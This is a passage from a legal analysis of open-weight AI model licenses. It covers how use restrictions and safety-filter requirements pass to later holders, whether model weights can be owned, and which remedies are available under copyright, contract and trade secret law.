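| Compression by quantization | Covered if copyright protects the weights | Covered as a modification | Probably covered |
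| Distillation from outputs | Probably not covered | Covered if the aim is similar performance | Naming duty applies; duty to pass on the agreement unclear |

If someone averages M with nine other models, M contributes only a tenth of each weight, yet OpenRAIL-M's restrictions cover the whole merged model. An adapter file contains none of the original weights, so B could argue that publishing one copies nothing of A's. OpenRAIL-M's "all modifications" probably covers the adapter anyway.

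Under OpenRAIL-M, whether a distilled model counts as a derivative depends on the purpose of the training. Training a general chatbot on M's answers to make it behave like M clearly creates a derivative. But suppose a company uses M to sort 10,000 emails into spam and ordinary mail, then trains a small spam filter on the results. The filter imitates M on that one task and can do nothing else M does, and the license's definition of a derivative doesn't make clear whether this counts as performing similarly to M.

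The Llama 4 license requires models trained on Llama's outputs to include "Llama" in their names, but its requirement to pass on a copy of the license covers only Llama itself, its derivative works, and products that contain either. A model distilled from Llama's outputs contains none of Llama's weights, so unless it counts as a derivative work, it could carry Llama's name without Meta's use restrictions.

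A contract can still bind a developer who downloads a model and agrees to treat distilled versions as derivatives. One participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, defends such clauses on this basis but sees two problems. Someone who collects answers through an online service, or copies answers that other people have published, may never have seen the license. It would also be expensive to prove that a particular small model came from a particular large one. A company hosting the model could bind its own customers by putting the duty in its terms, but this wouldn't bind people who copy published answers.

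An American decision on AI-written code offers distillers an argument by analogy. Programmers had complained that the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without its copyright notices. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned that the tools had created new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing notices from existing works. A distiller could similarly describe its model as a new work from which nobody removed A's license. The analogy is limited because the case concerned a statute on copyright notices and did not decide whether the tools' output infringed copyright.

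### Further restrictions and *Neo4j v. PureThink*

The GPL forbids anyone who passes a program on to impose "further restrictions" on the next user. It allows a few additions, such as warranty disclaimers and duties to preserve credit, but not a ban on weapons work. B therefore couldn't add a filter requirement to a GPL model. B also couldn't publish a merge of a GPL model and an OpenRAIL-M model if both licenses cover the result, because OpenRAIL-M requires use restrictions that the GPL forbids.

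The dispute in *Neo4j v. PureThink* was over whether the original author can add restrictions to a copyleft license. Neo4j, a database company, released a product under the full text of the AGPL plus the Commons Clause, a short addition that prohibits selling the software. John Mark Suhy, who ran PureThink, removed the clause and offered the program as free and open source. He relied on a sentence in section 7 of the AGPL. When a program's notice places it under the AGPL but adds a further restriction, that sentence allows the recipient to "remove that term."

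The trial court sided with Neo4j. In a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, it reasoned that "you" in the license means the licensee, so the license stops licensees from adding restrictions but leaves the copyright owner free to choose its own terms. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC* (2022), but that decision set no precedent and only kept a preliminary injunction in force.

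In *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, Bradley Kühn (2022), who helped write the AGPL, argues that the court got this backwards. He recalls that the drafters aimed the permission to remove added terms at original authors who advertised a program as GPL software and then added their own restrictions. Other parts of the license already protected users against restrictions from later distributors. Kühn accepts that Neo4j could have written a license with any terms it liked, even one that borrowed much of the AGPL's text under another name. But Neo4j had kept the whole AGPL, including that permission.

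Kühn's reading of the removal sentence is better. The court's point about "you" explains who may not impose restrictions. But in the removal sentence, "you" is the person who received the program, and the sentence doesn't mention who added the term. Enforcing that sentence would not override Neo4j's right to choose its terms, since Neo4j chose a license that contained it.

The trial court was not persuaded, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit on a full appeal. Kühn's organization, the Software Freedom Conservancy, announced its own brief in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025). According to Heise's news report *Possible precedent*, the attempt to submit it failed and the Free Software Foundation then intervened. The appeal was still pending when the foundation announced its brief in March 2025.

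Developers of open-weight models would do better not to add a safety clause to the GPL or AGPL. The clause will bind recipients if the trial court's reading prevails, but any recipient can delete it if Kühn's does. A separate license, such as OpenRAIL-M or Meta's, avoids this problem because it gives recipients no permission to remove terms.

### What the next user gets

The GPL gives something in return to the people it binds. Carla receives the source code and the right to change it, so she has a reason to complain if Ben withholds either. Ben has to share his improvements when he distributes them, but he can also use improvements other people publish. Users who care about the code therefore have a reason to keep the license attached to it.

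When B passes on use restrictions, C mainly receives a list of things it must not do. The restrictions benefit potential victims of misuse, who usually have no connection with B or C and won't know if the terms disappear. C may even prefer a version without the terms. A careful company has some reason to want the correct license, because a missing one could leave it without permission to use the model. But a model with no restrictions would avoid that legal risk just as well.

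### How often the terms disappear

License drift is the loss or replacement of a model's terms as it passes into later models and applications. A 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues is the most detailed measurement of drift in applications. They collected information on about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, then searched for 9,112 popular models in Python files on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They confirmed that roughly 140,000 projects called a model rather than just mentioning it, then compared each model's license with the licenses they found in the project.

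One study counted 128,568 violations among 362,424 links between a model and a project, or 35.5%. In 109,214 of these violations, or 30% of all links, the model had a machine-learning license, the category that includes use restrictions, and the project had a permissive license. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licenses led to a project in the same category, compared with 25.3% for copyleft models. The difference is consistent with users having more reason to preserve copyleft, but programmers who choose copyleft models may simply be more committed to it.

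The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a violation. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found rates of only 1.1% and 3.2%. Their own rules added a requirement, found in many model licenses, that an application include the original terms. That is a reasonable reading of those licenses, but the study counts code that calls a model, not copies of the weights. A project under the MIT license may download Llama from Meta's page when someone runs it, and that person could still have to accept Meta's terms first. The figure is better evidence that programmers ignore model licenses than that users receive weights without the license terms.

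Most of the violations would be easy to fix, since the researchers' software could find at least one compatible license for the project in 86.4% of cases. This suggests carelessness more than a real conflict between the licenses.

The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues supports this explanation. On GitHub, 74.2% of permissively licensed projects had both the license text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of permissively licensed models on Hugging Face. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept its notice. Permissive licenses require little more than these notices, so people who omit them are unlikely to take more care with a long list of banned uses.

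License terms also get lost when one model is built from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied model family trees and found that licenses tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive or copyleft ones, often in violation of the original license. In *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (May 2026), the analyst firm RedMonk mentions models that their makers trained using Llama and then released under Apache 2.0, and points out that people cannot pass on rights they don't have.

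RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models and found that almost 70% had no license. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, had earlier searched for models using the words "open" and "open source" and reported that at least half of the roughly 20,000 he found had none. Neither figure shows how many of these models were derived from a model with use restrictions, and many may be experiments that nobody else uses.

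Toscano suggests that sites like Hugging Face require people to select a license when they upload a model, and check that it is valid. A site could also compare the license with the base model's, since many uploaders already name the base model on the page. This would catch careless mistakes on the site itself, but not copies on mirror sites like the one D used.

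## Whether anyone owns model weights

Even if a hosting site made sure that every copy of M carried A's license, the license might do little to bind D. If A has no copyright or similar right in the weights, D does not need A's permission to use them.

Ownership of model weights matters little to a developer that uses a permissive license, because users lose nothing if they receive permission they didn't need, but it matters much more to a developer that wants to restrict use. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* lists copyright, database rights and trade secrets as overlapping legal regimes that can apply to a model. Each has different requirements, and released weights may not qualify for protection under any of them.

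### The argument against copyright

Henderson and Lemley argue that American developers probably have no copyright in their weights. Their first reason is that copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office stated in 2023 that a person must have had creative control over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compared someone who types a prompt into an image generator to a client who instructs a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Training is similar. A developer chooses the data and the method, but an algorithm sets the weights, so nobody at A decided that a particular weight in M should be 0.1 instead of 1.2.

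A work must also be original to qualify for copyright, and effort doesn't make it original. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court denied copyright in the listings of a telephone directory because arranging names alphabetically took no creativity. Spending $100 million on training therefore doesn't give a developer a copyright claim. The developer could instead claim that it selected the training data creatively. But many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley don't consider taking everything on the internet a creative selection. Even a creative selection would give the developer rights only in the selection, and a file of weights rarely resembles the collection of texts used to train it.

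Copyright also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, however someone writes them down. A cookbook's author can stop others from copying the text but not from following the recipes. Weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and courts have long refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

Object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs, is the obvious counterexample. It is functional and people can't read it, yet copying it infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code by translating a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. Caldeira (2025), a Red Hat executive writing for a Linux Foundation project, also classifies weights as data, not software code. Henderson and Lemley's answer is sound, but it again relies on the authorship requirement, since object code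 is just as functional as weights. The functional exclusion still strengthens the case against copyright, because a developer can hardly point to any part of the weights that it chose for a reason other than performance.

Copyright probably does protect the inference software. That doesn't help A much, because D can run M with somebody else's software.

### The case for copyright

The best analogy for developers is photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light, even though the camera recorded the image. If B's staff write 2,000 sample conversations in a distinctive style, fine-tune M on them, compare ten resulting models and publish the one that sounds best, B has likewise made creative choices that a machine carried out.

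The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* acknowledges that high-level control over training might be enough for authorship, but adds that the result is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainer an author.

The analogy weakens at the last step. The photographer chose the picture for how it looked, but B chose its model for what it writes and never looked at the weights. B owns the copyright in the 2,000 conversations, but that copyright doesn't obviously extend to numbers that an algorithm computed from them. The argument is still stronger for B than for A if A trained M on most of the public web.

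No American court has settled whether anyone owns model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no settled precedent in 2026, although it considers copyright in weights unlikely. The nearest ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, about a picture that Stephen Thaler said his machine had made by itself. According to Ham's blog post on the case, the appeals court pointed out that the Copyright Act mentions an author's widow, children and heirs, which a machine can't have. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, and the law firm Finnegan reported that this left the human authorship requirement intact. A developer's claim to weights would differ from Thaler's because the developer would credit its engineers as the authors, not the machine.

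Official statements have also addressed outputs rather than weights. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. A court that accepted this would probably doubt that training a model makes someone the author of its weights, since choosing a dataset determines individual weights even less directly than a prompt determines a picture.

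### The Beijing ruling on a copied model

A Chinese court has protected a developer against the copying of its model weights on grounds other than copyright. The video app Douyin had a model that turned users' faces into cartoon characters in real time. Its developers trained the model on characters hand-drawn by artists and matching real-life data. Douyin launched the effect in June 2020, and the company Yiruike launched a similar one less than two months later.

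The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that Douyin's and Yiruike's models were nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process images. Yiruike had no evidence of substantial differences. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court ruled on March 31, 2025 that Douyin could rely on the law against unfair competition but not on copyright law. The court found that Douyin had invested heavily in its model and gained a commercial advantage from it, and that Yiruike had taken that advantage in breach of business ethics.

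China's Supreme People's Court published the ruling that September as a typical case, a category meant to make lower courts more consistent (China IP Law Update, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*). A vice-president of the Beijing court said the decision filled a regulatory gap (Cao, 2026, *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*).

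The ruling didn't depend on any promise by Yiruike, so the same theory could apply to someone who never agreed to A's license. But the court emphasized that the two effects were close substitutes and that the companies competed for the same users. D, who runs M privately, takes no customers from A. A has also invited everyone to copy M, so it would have to argue that ignoring a safety term is unfair competition, which is quite different from secretly taking a rival's model.

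### Database rights in Europe and computer-generated works in Britain

The European Union gives database makers a separate right that requires no creativity. A maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that this right might cover weights.

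EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually. Anyone can look up a single weight in M, but the number means nothing alone. The post relies on a case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a topographical map as a database. The court reasoned that an extracted item only needs to have value for third parties interested in it, not for the typical user. This supports treating M as a database, although a person interested in M usually wants all the weights and has no use for a single one.

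The investment requirement is harder to meet. In a case about lists of horses and races, the court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating new material. Training seems to create weights, so money spent on it may not count. The post suggests two replies. One is that weights are only numbers and so existed before training, but this would make the distinction between collecting and creating meaningless for any table of figures. The other, which is more plausible, is that weights represent information already in the training data, but a court would have to accept that computing new numbers from a text is a way of collecting the text.

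If a court did accept it, the right would give A much of what A wants. It would bind D without D's agreement and cover fine-tuned versions that still used a substantial part of M. Substantial new investment in retraining could also start another 15-year term. But only makers based in the EU can hold the right, which would exclude American and Chinese developers, though a French developer such as Mistral might have it.

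British law might give A more protection. A 1988 statute protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* explains that the statute treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as its author. A arranged the training of M, so this would solve the authorship problem. A would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, because the rule covers only these kinds of work.

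The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) proposes removing this protection unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. Developers could then argue that weights are AI-assisted human works, relying again on the photography analogy.

### Copies of other people's works inside the weights

Whether A owns M's weights is a separate question from whether the weights contain copies of the books and songs in M's training data. If M has memorized a song, the songwriter may have a claim against A and against anyone who copies M, but that claim gives A no right to enforce a safety term.

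Courts disagree on whether model weights are copies of the works used to train them. Britain's High Court held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not infringing copies, because the model had never stored any copyrighted work, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. A Munich court took the opposite view in a case about song lyrics, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees with the Munich court, at least where a model has memorized a work, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the U.S. copyright statute doesn't settle whether weights are a copy.

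A developer could write a few stories, train a model to memorize them, and claim that everyone who copies the model copies the stories. Henderson and Lemley consider this technically dubious and doubt that a developer would try it. The developer would have to tell a court that models store the works they learn from, which is what authors suing AI companies want to prove.

### Contract without ownership

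B's promise to A doesn't depend on who owns the weights, but B must have made the promise. American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button. They less consistently enforce terms when a page only has a notice near a button saying that terms apply, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit described terms merely posted somewhere on a website as unenforceable. Meta and Stability AI require users to click before downloading from their official pages, but Henderson and Lemley found a third-party service offering Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page.

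A valid contract can still fail because contract law is state law, and federal copyright law displaces ("preempts") some state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to a copyright owner's, such as control over copying and adapting a work. It applies even to many things that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress deliberately left them free to use. A could therefore lose its copyright claim because M has no human author, then lose its contract claim because A was using the contract to replace the missing copyright.

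A developer could try to save its contract from preemption under section 301 of the Copyright Act by arguing that weights fall outside copyright's subject matter. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about ideas. Henderson and Lemley think the decision was wrong, but they know of no case on whether machine-made works fall within copyright's subject matter. To make this argument, the developer would have to concede that it has no copyright in the weights.

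Three cases show how far apart the courts are.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) concerned a telephone directory on disc. The terms in the box allowed only noncommercial use, but Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online and charged for access. Although the listings had no copyright, as in *Feist*, the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts have followed him.

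In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms of service by displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google argued that it had paid the people who did. The court held that copyright law displaced the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which is a copyright owner's right.

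In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup of a federal trial court in California used a different test. Bright Data had copied public posts from the social network X and sold the data. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, and found that it would. X had only a nonexclusive license from its users, so it had no right to exclude others from the posts. Its terms would also have eliminated fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, and given X control over facts, such as user names, that Congress had left free for anyone to use. *ProCD* didn't address this kind of conflict, so even courts that follow *ProCD* could adopt Alsup's test.

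Henderson and Lemley count the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, among the courts that reject *ProCD*. The Second Circuit includes New York and the Ninth includes California, so the disagreement affects many technology companies.

The cases create a problem for a license meant to follow a model. *ProCD* protects contracts because they bind only the people who agree to them. Judge Alsup objected to X's terms because one company had imposed them on hundreds of millions of users, which made them resemble a private copyright system. As A's terms reach more of the later holders of M, they look more like the system he refused to enforce. He distinguished individually negotiated contracts between sophisticated parties, so A would have a stronger case if it negotiated separate agreements with the largest hosting companies.

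### Safety terms and bans on competition

Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Henderson and Lemley consider these bans the terms most likely to fail. A developer that doesn't own a model's answers is trying to control how others copy and build on them, much as Genius tried to control lyrics it didn't own. Many developers also defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use. Courts may not want to let them forbid the same practice by contract, and antitrust law gives them another reason to refuse.

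A ban on writing malware has a better chance. Most courts ask whether a state-law claim requires something beyond copying that changes the claim's nature. If a customer uses M to attack a water company, A's complaint is about the attack and would be the same if the customer had copied nothing. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a case in which Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers to advertise clothes without their consent. The surfers' claim survived because it concerned the use of their identities, not just republication of the picture.

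Safety terms could still fail under Judge Alsup's test if a court saw them as private control over material nobody owns. But he suggested that state privacy laws should survive because they serve purposes outside copyright, and a ban on deceiving voters or writing malware could survive for the same reason. Henderson and Lemley would make an exception for safety terms that disguise commercial restrictions. That disguise is easier to allege when a license contains both kinds of terms, as Meta's does.

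This reasoning supports the flow-down clause less strongly, because a duty to attach A's license to every copy and every fine-tuned version of M concerns distribution and adaptation, which copyright law governs. A duty to run a filter concerns how someone operates M. A court could therefore enforce B's promise not to attack anyone but refuse to enforce B's promise to pass the ban on to C.

State-law claims that don't require a promise, such as unjust enrichment, are unlikely to protect weights, because copyright law also displaces them when they are based on copying. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected such a claim by website owners over the way Google displayed their pages.

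### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can apply to someone who has no agreement with the secret's owner. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue someone who uses the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from a person who broke a duty of confidence.

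Suppose A gives M to B before any release, under an agreement that requires secrecy and a working filter. An employee of B sends the weights to D, who recognizes what they are. A can sue D, even though the two have no contract. If D instead got the weights from a mirror site and had no reason to suspect a leak, A has no claim against D, at least until D learns where they came from.

A safety term could therefore depend on secrecy. A would permit B to use M only with the filter on, and using M without it could count as misappropriation of the secret as well as breach of contract. This approach suits models that a developer shares with a few hosts or safety testers, and weights stolen from a laboratory. It doesn't suit an open-weight release, because a file isn't secret if anyone can get it by clicking "I agree", and most open-weight licenses allow recipients to share the model.

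Leaks can also end secrecy in practice. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies soon spread online. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies, but gave up as copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. The person who leaks a secret stays liable, but the owner has little hope of a successful claim against someone who downloads it after thousands of others have.

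Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, or working out a secret by studying a product. It is unclear whether distillation counts, since it imitates a model's behavior without necessarily revealing its weights. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption problems for standard terms that forbid lawful reverse engineering.

### Copyleft without copyright: open source seeds

Plant breeders have already tried to create copyleft without copyright. Seeds resemble weights because each recipient can make more of them, and copyright doesn't cover a plant variety. Patents and plant variety rights can cover one, but a breeder has to apply and pay for them. Many breeders who want to share their seeds also object to anyone owning these rights.

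The Open Source Seed Initiative, an American group founded in 2012, first planned a license that would let anyone grow, save, sell and breed from a variety as long as they never restricted other people's use of it or its descendants. The drafts became too long and complicated to print on a seed packet, and each new grower would have had to accept them. In 2014 the group instead adopted a short pledge, which asks recipients not to restrict others' use of the seeds or their descendants and to include the pledge whenever they pass them on. The group relies mainly on growers' sense of obligation rather than the courts to uphold the pledge.

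The German project OpenSourceSeeds chose a license, which it introduced in 2017 with a tomato called Sunviva. People accept the terms by acquiring the seeds or opening the packet. They may not claim patents or variety rights on the seeds or anything they breed from them, and they must pass the same terms on. Because this is a chain of contracts, it has the same weakness as OpenRAIL-M and doesn't bind people who never agreed to the terms, such as a gardener who gets unlabeled seeds from a neighbor.

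Open seeds have some protection even when the chain breaks. A patent requires novelty, so once a variety is public, a stranger can't validly patent that same variety, although a new variety bred from it might qualify. Public release therefore provides part of the protection that the license is meant to provide. Releasing model weights reduces protection instead, because it lets D run M without a filter and ends any trade secret that might have stopped D.

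A pledge like the one used for seeds would also be easier to write for model weights than to rely on. The seed pledge works best among people who want seeds to stay free. Many hosting companies might keep a short, readable safety pledge for similar reasons, but someone who wants an unfiltered model has no such reason to keep it.

### Which theories bind B, C and D

In the example, B accepted A's license, C accepted the same terms from B, and D downloaded M without seeing any terms. The table assumes that A has released M publicly, except in the row on confidential sharing.

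| Theory | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright, if weights qualify | Bound | Bound | Bound when copying M, if A's license restricts even private use |
| British computer-generated work, if weights qualify | Bound in the UK | Bound in the UK | Bound in the UK, on the same condition |
| EU database right, if weights qualify and A is based in the EU | Bound in the EU | Bound in the EU | Bound in the EU for extracting or reusing a substantial part |
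| Chinese unfair competition law | Possibly, if B competes with A | Possibly, if C competes with A | Probably free |
| Contract | Bound to A, unless copyright law displaces the term | Bound to B, with the same exception | Free |
| Trade secret, after public release | Free | Free | Free |
| Trade secret, if A shared M only in confidence | Bound | Bound if C knew or should have known of the duty | Bound if D knew or should have known of the breach |
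| Pledge | Morally bound if B made it | Morally bound if C made it | Free |

If Henderson and Lemley are right, A's claims in the United States after a public release are limited to those in the contract row and to whatever safety duties survive preemption. A can enforce C's duties directly only if the law lets someone outside the agreement between B and C sue.

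## What happens when a license is broken, and who can sue

Even if a court accepts that A has a copyright in M and that B and C agreed to valid terms, A may get very little from suing C for switching off the safety filter. The outcome depends largely on how A worded the requirement to keep the filter on and how much A lost from the breach. If A decides not to sue, probably no one else can enforce the license.

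### Conditions and promises

A condition in a license limits the permission itself, while a covenant is only a contractual promise. Suppose an author lets a theater perform a play during May. If the theater performs it in June, it infringes the copyright because it has no permission for that month. If the theater also promised the author two free tickets and forgot to send them, it has only broken a contract.

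The leading American case on this distinction in open source licenses concerned software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control the trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included files from DecoderPro but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that Jacobsen's license required.

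In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected the trial court's view that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. The license called its terms conditions and let people modify and distribute the files "provided that" they followed those terms, a phrase that usually creates a condition under California law. The court also found that the terms served Jacobsen's economic interests, because the required notices led later users back to his project, where some of them might help improve it.

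Two years later, another appeals court added a second requirement. Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft, and MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels automatically. Blizzard's terms banned such programs. Running the game copies its code into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that anyone who played with Glider was copying the code without permission.

In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. Players had agreed not to use automatic programs, but the terms didn't make their license depend on keeping that agreement. Delaware law governed the terms, and Delaware courts read an unclear term as a promise rather than a condition where they can, because someone who breaks a condition can lose all their rights.

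The court also held that Blizzard's claim would have failed even with clearer wording. Breaking a license condition infringes copyright only if the condition has a link, or "nexus", to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. The court borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a license lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading. Without this rule, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the license depend on avoiding it.

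### Safety terms under the two cases

A developer can meet the first requirement through careful drafting. OpenRAIL-M's flow-down clause already meets it by allowing distribution "provided that" the distributor meets a list of conditions. But the license's list of banned uses begins with "You agree not to", which resembles Blizzard's wording. A developer could easily rewrite a ban as a condition.

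Drafting can't supply the link that *MDY* requires, and for many safety terms there isn't one.

| Term in A's license | Exclusive right involved | Claim if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use M to attack infrastructure | None | Contract only |
| Run a separate filter whenever M is in use | None | Contract only |
| Do not train M to stop refusing dangerous requests | Adaptation | Copyright, if worded as a condition |
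| Distribute M only together with its filter | Distribution | Copyright, if worded as a condition |
| Include this license with every copy | Distribution | Copyright, if worded as a condition |

The first two rows matter most for safety. Someone who uses M to attack a water company copies the weights into memory, but players who used Glider also copied the game into memory, and the court didn't accept that as a link. *MDY* also casts doubt on whether A could reach D by permitting even the first download only to people who run the filter. Downloading makes a copy, but A's complaint would be about how D runs M afterward.

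A safeguard inside the weights gets better protection than a separate program, because removing it usually means modifying the model. A developer that wants a copyright claim therefore has a reason to train safeguards into the model, although trained-in safeguards are fragile. The developer could also forbid distributing the model without its filter. That condition would bind B and C when they pass M on, but not someone who downloads both and runs the model without the filter.

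Whether the use bans or the flow-down clause is easier to enforce depends on whether A has a copyright. If it does, the flow-down clause is easier to enforce as a condition, because it concerns distribution. If A has only a contract, the ban on attacks is more likely than the flow-down clause to survive preemption. A license with both kinds of term will probably have a weak part however a court decides the ownership question.

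The Ninth Circuit suggested one exception to the link requirement. A licensee who keeps using a work without paying for it arguably infringes copyright, because payment has a special connection to all commercial copyright licenses. A developer that charges for its model may therefore find it easier to enforce the payment term than a term requiring users to keep its filter in place.

### Injunctions and damages

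A would probably want an injunction first, a court order that makes C restore the filter or stop hosting M. The Federal Circuit reasoned that damages are so speculative when no money changes hands that a free license's restrictions might be meaningless without an injunction to enforce them.

The trial court still refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction in January 2009, for the second time, because he had not shown that he would suffer irreparable harm without it, according to Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer District Court Again Denies Preliminary Injunction* (2009). Courts in the Ninth Circuit had traditionally presumed such harm in copyright cases, but a 2006 Supreme Court decision about patents had put the presumption in doubt. A would face a further difficulty, because the irreparable harm from an unfiltered model would mostly fall on other people. A could point to damage to its own reputation,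 and to the public interest, which courts also consider.

Damages are less promising. Suppose C earns $2 million from hosting M without the filter, and a customer uses the service to do $10 million of damage to a water company. Contract damages would compensate A only for its own loss, which may be zero because A charged nothing for M and was not attacked. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate contract damages. The Northern District of California then dismissed the contract claim in 2009, partly because Jacobsen alleged only that he "has been harmed" and identified no specific loss. The judge gave him a chance to amend the complaint.

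Copyright damages can be larger. As the Ninth Circuit explains in *MDY*, the owner can recover its own losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. A could seek whatever part of C's $2 million came from the infringement. If A chose statutory damages instead and M counted as one work, it could get at most $150,000. Neither calculation includes the water company's $10 million. A can recover copyright damages only if the filter duty passes the test in *MDY*.

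Blizzard was much better placed to prove a loss. It claimed to have received 465,000 complaints about automatic players in a little over three years, and it spent $940,000 a year responding to them. A developer that gives its model away and has no contact with most users will rarely have figures like these. It could try to prove what it spent investigating the misuse, or which customers it lost after the attack became public. It could also set a fixed sum for each breach in the license, though courts refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of loss.

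### Termination and deletion

If C breaks a promise, A can get around the link requirement by terminating C's license. C then has no permission to do anything that requires a license, so distributing or modifying M after termination could infringe A's copyright, even though switching off the filter did not.

It is less clear whether C would have to stop running M. American copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make the temporary copy needed to run it. World of Warcraft players could not rely on this rule because the court treated them as licensees who did not own their copies, partly because Blizzard tightly restricted transfers of the game. Most open-weight licenses let people share the model freely, so C could argue that it owns its copy and may keep running it. A might answer that the rule covers only computer programs and that weights are data, but this would undermine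 any attempt by A to compare weights with object code.

Blizzard's terms required players to destroy their copies of the game after termination, but Blizzard didn't have to rely on players to comply, because the game worked only through its servers. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect Glider and disconnect the players who used it. MDY redesigned Glider to avoid Warden, and the Ninth Circuit held MDY liable for that under a separate statute on bypassing access controls, even though Glider's users had not infringed any copyright.

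Copies of an open-weight model can run without contacting the developer's servers. The developer can demand that a user delete a copy, but it has to trust the user's word or ask a court to order the deletion, and the user can download another copy the same day. Deletion is a more serious threat to a company like C, which would have to move its customers to a different model and would have trouble hiding it if it kept using the old one.

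### Vague bans

Before A gets any of these remedies, it has to prove that someone broke a term, which can be hard if the term is vague. Kate Downing, an open source lawyer, criticized RAIL licenses on this ground in her 2023 article "AI Licensing Can't Balance 'Open' with 'Responsible'". If a ban is vague, users can't tell what they have to avoid, and a court may be reluctant to punish them for guessing wrong.

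The Stable Diffusion 2 license, which Henderson and Lemley reproduce, bans exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group defined by age or other characteristics. The ban applies only if the user does this to "materially distort" the behavior of someone in the group in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Suppose a company uses the model to make diet advertisements for teenagers. Advertising is meant to change behavior, and some teenagers may develop eating disorders. A court would have to decide how much influence counts as distortion and how likely the harm must be. Courts often resolve such doubts against whoever wrote the contract, which here is the developer.

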